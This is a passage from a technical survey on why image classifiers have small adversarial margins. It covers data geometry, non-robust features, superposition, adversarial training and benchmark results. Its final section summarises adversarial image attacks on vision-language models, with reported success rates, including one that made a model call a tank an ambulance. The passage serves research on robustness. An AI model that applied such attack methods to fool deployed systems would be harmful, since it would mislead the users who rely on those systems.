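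Changing a few training images can move the boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 training images with their adversarial versions, and continued training. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed much less near a set of 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

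### Margins and accuracy under attack

An image withstands every perturbation of size ε exactly when its margin exceeds ε. A network's true accuracy under attack is therefore the share of images that it classifies correctly with a margin above ε, and any gap between the measured values of the two comes from imperfect attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues compared them on 32 adversarially trained networks, using the FAB attack to estimate ℓ∞ margins for 10,000 test images. At ε = 8/255, the share of images classified correctly with a margin above ε differed from the accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The two estimates are not fully independent, because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB.

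They also tested whether a network's scores could be used to identify the images near the boundary. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare each image's input margin with the gap between its two highest class scores, which is the multi-class counterpart of the output margin. The correlation is 1 if both quantities put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks. At 0.75, the image with the larger score gap also has the larger input margin in about seven of every eight pairs.

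This is consistent with the earlier point that a large output margin is no evidence of a large input margin. Rescaling the weights changes all of a network's score gaps together, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues rank images within one network. In a linear two-class classifier, ranking images by output margin would exactly match ranking them by input margin, because the slope is the same everywhere. The high correlations suggest that in adversarially trained networks, too, the scores change at a similar rate near most images.

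A small Lipschitz constant alone would not produce this result. It guarantees that an image with a large score gap is far from the boundary, but an image with a small gap may also be far from it. Ngnawé and colleagues conjecture that the feature map multiplies distances towards the boundary by roughly the same factor for every image. They support this with their finding that the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example correlates with both margins.

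The two exceptions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and both came from training methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. The score gap takes little compute to measure, but it is a less useful warning of fragile predictions for these two models. A threshold that catches 95% of the images with margins below 8/255 also flags about 83% of their robust images, compared with 23% for a ResNet-18 from standard adversarial training.

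For these two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the penultimate features, using 5,000 training images. The correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62, so the features contain information about the distance to the boundary that the score gap does not.

The results may not carry over to ordinary training, where nearly all images lie within 8/255 of the boundary and there are few robust images to distinguish from fragile ones. Very long training could also destroy the information about an image's distance to the boundary. If neural collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same features and score gap, whatever their distances.

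## Whether the data or the training limits the margins of image classifiers

Training can be responsible for a small margin only if the images allow a larger one. The training images clearly do, because a different training method achieves much larger margins on most of them. Margins much larger than those from ordinary training are also possible on new images, but nobody knows how large they can get.

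### How far apart the classes are

If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, no classifier can give both a margin above D/2. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The table compares half the smallest distance with the usual attack size, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

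| Images | Usual attack size | Half the smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Test images were even farther from training images of other classes.

Yang and colleagues also prove that separated classes allow a robust classifier. Suppose every possible positive input is at least 2r from every possible negative one. Let

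f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r.

On a positive input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so f changes by less than 1. The sign of f is therefore correct everywhere within r of the data.

The theorem is about all possible inputs, whereas the measurements cover only a finite sample, which can be well separated even when the classes touch. Suppose 50,000 images each consist of 3,072 random values between 0 and 1, and each image is labelled by whether its average value is above 0.5. Almost certainly, every two of these images differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value, so the sample is over four times as well separated as CIFAR-10. Yet shifting every value of a typical image by 0.0035, less than one step of an 8-bit file,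 is enough to change its correct label. A classifier that follows the labelling rule must therefore have tiny margins on these data, even though the nearest-neighbour rule has large margins on the sample.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, because they found none between the training and test sets. But they would have found none in the artificial example either. Human vision is better evidence that photographs differ from that example. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that people classify natural images accurately and are hard to fool with small perturbations. A robust classifier for photographs therefore exists, but a network may not be able to learn one from 50,000 labelled images.

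### Limits from high-dimensional geometry

Some theorems imply that every classifier has small margins, however it is trained. They use the fact that, in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills half the space. So if a classifier assigns at most half the space to a class, almost every point in that class's region is close to the boundary.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density of the class, which is 1 if its images are spread evenly over the whole cube of possible images. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of the boundary with probability at least

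1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%, and this ε is small compared with the length of a random image of CIFAR-10 size, which is about 32. But real images are far from evenly spread. If each of the 3,072 values could vary over only half its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing for ε below about 18. For ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, this formula guarantees nothing even with U = 1.

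Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier can withstand perturbations of length ε on nearly all inputs only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that it lies almost entirely in a region whose volume shrinks at least as fast as exp(−nε). Here n is the number of dimensions, and inputs have length at most 1. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, exp(−nε) is about 10⁻¹³³. They also prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in its own region and these regions are far enough apart. The proof does not give a general way to learn this classifier from examples.

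In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study data on high-dimensional spheres and prove that the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error, whatever the model. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the same geometry implies that an error rate of 1% puts at least half the points within about 0.10 of an error. Doubling this distance would require an error rate of about two in a million. On such data, a few remaining errors can be enough to make the margin small, but photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere.

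*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the even spread with the more realistic assumption that a smooth function, such as an image-generating network, turns normally distributed numbers into images. If this function stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class contains more than half the images, at least 83% of the images are within 2L of any classifier's boundary.

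For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, they calculated that at least a quarter of images must have a margin of at most 10% of the image's length. They then measured how large a perturbation was enough to change real networks' predicted class for a quarter of the images. For an ordinary Wide ResNet, it was 0.02% of the image's length, 500 times smaller than the limit. The true limit may be lower than 10%, because the estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative. Even so, the theorem does not explain why ordinary networks are so fragile.

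### The same digits at a higher resolution

Shafahi and colleagues also give an example that separates the effect of training from that of the data. They enlarge MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. The larger images contain the same information, but the Euclidean distances between them are b times as large. The best achievable margin is also b times as large, because a classifier for the large images can average each block and then apply any classifier for the small images. Averaging reduces a perturbation of length r on the large image to one of length at most r/b on the small image.

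Ordinary training did not achieve this gain, and the networks became easier to fool as the images grew, even though larger margins were available. Leftover starting weights may contribute, because the enlarged images lie exactly in a subspace. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the network doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theory predicts for the best classifier. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the limit for MNIST, but the same doubling would occur if every network reached, for example, only half the best margin.

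The data also affect how easily a network is fooled. CIFAR-10 images and MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136), but the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than the MNIST networks, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which may reduce the largest margin any classifier can reach.

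### More data or larger networks

A robust classifier may exist but require more examples to learn than an accurate one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues study two classes with normally distributed noise around opposite means. In this setting, a single example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, but not a classifier that resists ℓ∞ attacks. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), learning a robust classifier in d dimensions takes at least order √d examples.

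A classifier can need more examples for a large ℓ∞ margin than for high accuracy. For example, suppose inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates, each with mean 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and noise with standard deviation 5. If we use one positive example as the weight vector w, the noise mostly averages out, and the classifier typically makes fewer than one error in 5,000 on new inputs. But the effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, where noise does not cancel. This sum is about 40,700, compared with 10,000 if w were the true mean, so the typical ℓ∞ margin is about 0.25 instead of 1. Using the average of 25 positive examples as w raises the margin to 0.86, and using the average of 100 raises it to 0.99.

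In this example, no better optimiser or loss can replace the missing data, so a shortage of data is an alternative to the explanations based on gradient descent. But it only concerns new inputs, so it cannot explain why a network has small margins on its training images.

Network size might also be a limit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting data smoothly can take d times as many parameters as merely fitting them. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states the bound as

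Lipschitz constant ≳ ε√(nd/p),

for n examples in d dimensions and p parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is how far the training error falls below the level of the noise in the labels. A function with a bounded slope therefore needs roughly nd parameters, which is about 150 million for CIFAR-10 and 190 billion for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.

These figures are not thresholds for robust image classification. The law assumes noisy labels and inputs spread out in all d dimensions. If only the 216 directions that contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 count, the requirement falls to about 11 million parameters. The law also concerns the function's steepest slope anywhere, while an example's margin depends only on the function near that example.

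Later work has changed the assumptions about the data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* proves the same bound for some distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the class of functions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) allow any bounded data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, but get weaker bounds, of order √(n/p) for neural networks and n^(1/d) for arbitrary functions. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the second bound is too weak to show that the number of images forces the function to be steep.

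### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are fragile because they learn real patterns in the data. Some of these patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict the label well but are so faint that people do not notice them and a small perturbation reverses them. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for using them.

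Their best-known experiment trains a network on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take an ordinary trained network and an image, for example of a dog.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that the network classifies it as another class, for example "cat".
3. Give the image the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on images made this way, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

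The new network recognises real cats, although its training images labelled "cat" did not look like cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment and describes its two versions. In one, the new label is random, so the visible content of the image does not help to predict it. In the other, the new label depends on the original class, so the visible content is misleading. The networks learned the non-robust features in both versions.

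The earlier example with one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones shows how this can happen. The positive example is x = (1, 0.01, …, 0.01), and the negative example is −x. Subtracting 0.02 from every coordinate of x gives (0.98, −0.01, …, −0.01), which the classifier from ordinary training labels −1. Gradient descent from zero on this perturbed example, labeled −1, and its mirror image, labeled +1, gives a new classifier with weights proportional to (−0.98, 0.01, …, 0.01). Its weight on the strong coordinate has the wrong sign, but the weak coordinates together add 1 to its output on the original x. The output is therefore −0.98 + 1 = 0.02, so the new classifier labels x correctly.

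Much of this account describes small margins in different words. If a small perturbation reverses a feature and flips the label, the boundary is close to the image in the direction of that feature. The additional claim is that this direction carries information about the label. That claim fits the theorems on nearly orthogonal and clustered data, in which the harmful direction is the difference between class averages. It conflicts with explanations based on leftover random weights or on a coordinate that is the same in both classes, because a new network would learn nothing about the classes from perturbations in those directions. The experiment shows only that some adversarial perturbations are informative. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls perturbations that use no feature of the data "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of a particular network.

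The account also suggests why making a classifier robust might lower its accuracy. Suppose the strong coordinate had the wrong sign in 5% of examples. A classifier could then exceed 95% accuracy only by using the weak coordinates, which an attacker can reverse with changes of 0.02. Yang and colleagues argue that a similar example, by Tsipras and colleagues, forces a trade-off only when the attack is at least as large as the gap between the class means. They consider this condition unrealistic because standard attacks are smaller than the distances they measured. But the example with random images shows that distances within a sample are not enough to rule out a trade-off.

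### Features that share neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron outputs. This is called superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature also activates others slightly. This interference is usually small because most features are absent from any given image. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their interference adds up in the feature that decides the label.

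In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When each feature was present less often, the networks represented more features and became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks represented and roughly halved the average interference between them.

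Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in a real image network, so they compared ResNet-18 networks trained against attacks of different strengths. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's internal outputs as combinations of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the internal outputs of more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks have less superposition. In the last group of layers, adversarial images made with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. This evidence is indirect, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that it does not show how much of the fragility comes from superposition.

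Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism more closely in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their artificial inputs contain evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network passes these inputs through a layer with fewer units than classes. The perturbations PGD found closely matched those predicted from the interference between class directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

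This setting also gives another reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, different training runs arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

In vision transformers, interference explained the attacks better when the features before the output occupied fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues predicted how much each attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. When the layer before the output had 2 units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89. With 10 units it was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of feature dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation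 rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

Superposition alone also has a limited effect in a single linear layer. If n features have random directions in m dimensions, the sensitivity of one feature's readout rises by a factor of about √(n/m). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is a little over 2. A hundredfold increase would need 10,000 features per dimension, unless the interference builds up over several layers, as Gorton and Lewis propose.

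This account is compatible with small input margins, since interference can make a network sensitive to many directions at once. But it gives a different cause from the implicit-bias theorems. If networks are fragile because they have too few neurons for their features, adding neurons should help. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments on random data, making the network much wider hardly helped. Gradient descent can therefore make features share directions even when the network has enough neurons to represent them separately.

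### Adversarial training as a test

Adversarial training changes the training objective while the original images stay the same. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over the training set of

max loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all perturbations δ of size at most ε.

Adversarial training uses PGD to search for the worst δ before each update of the weights. If the images did not allow margins above ε, this training would fail on the training set.

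It mostly succeeds. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for PGD attacks of size 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet.

| Images | Training | Training images, attack | Test images, attack | Test images, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 93.5% | 43.5% | 83.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 7.4% | 7.9% | 93.5% |
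| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 90.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% |

PGD may have missed some adversarial examples, so the true accuracies under attack could be lower. But the failures of the ordinary networks are certain, and the difference is too large to come from the attack alone. The small margins on the CIFAR-10 training images are therefore a result of ordinary training, not of overlapping classes, a shortage of data or too small a network.

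Accuracy under attack is 50 points lower on CIFAR-10 test images than on training images. The amount of data may well be the limit here, as in the example of Schmidt and colleagues, but the training method also matters. Yang and colleagues combined dropout with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable outputs. This reduced the gap from 43 to 26 points and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%.

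Fawzi and colleagues measured margins on images from their CIFAR-10 generator. Adversarial training increased the perturbation needed to fool a Wide ResNet on a quarter of the images from 0.02% to 0.2% of the image's length. When the perturbed image also had to be one that the generator could produce, it grew only from 0.59% to 0.83%. Most of the gain was therefore in directions that lead away from realistic images, which supports the off-manifold explanations. The measurements by frequency described above also showed that margins grew most in directions that the training perturbations hardly used.

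Adversarial training gives leftover weights a gradient, makes fragile features less useful and reduces interference between features. It should therefore help whichever of these problems makes ordinary networks fragile, so its success does not show which one is responsible. For linear classifiers, it also speeds up convergence to the maximum-margin boundary, but slow convergence alone reduces the margin too little to explain the difference here.

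### The best results and their cost

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers that uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models in this ranking with ordinary ones. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The table gives the most robust model for each task in the comparison.

| Images | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model |
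|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four models use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training to make it more robust. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. That model has the same architecture as Bunzel's top-ranked model.

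The CIFAR-10 record is more than 30 points higher than Yang and colleagues' result for standard adversarial training, even though the attack was stronger and almost the same size. The test images have not changed, so overlapping classes did not cause most of the shortfall in 2020. A lack of training data may have caused part of it, since about a quarter of the models in the CIFAR-10 ranking used additional data.

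Comparing robust models with the best ordinary models exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have different designs. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. About half of all comparisons use a related design because no figure was available for the exact one. For the smaller ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average loss in accuracy was 3.5 points, and the most robust model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network of a similar design.

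For 18% of the CIFAR-10 test images, even the leading model classifies the original correctly but fails after an attacker changes it by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the share is 17% at 4/255. People would still recognise nearly all of these images after the change, so the remaining gap to human vision is probably close to these figures. The gap is hard to measure exactly because an attacker can compute the worst perturbation for a network but not for a person.

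### Models that combine images and text

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also be fooled. In recent studies, attacks on commercial models use perturbations computed on another network and rely on them to transfer to the target model. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on four vision-language models after JPEG compression, which can destroy fine perturbations. One attack, designed to survive such processing, succeeded on 51% of images for Llama 4 Maverick, 48% for Grok 4 Fast, and 43% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

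Newer models may be harder to fool, though the evidence covers only small models, none of them among the strongest available in late 2026. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both an image and its caption, then asked the model whether they matched. One attack fooled GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini about 69% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-5 nano and 47% for GPT-5 mini.

Results for open models vary even more. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a barely visible change made Granite-Vision-3.2-2B describe a military tank as an ambulance. Attacks aiming for a particular wrong description succeeded more than 45% of the time on that model at the larger perturbation sizes, but the rate stayed around 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. A different attack might succeed more often.
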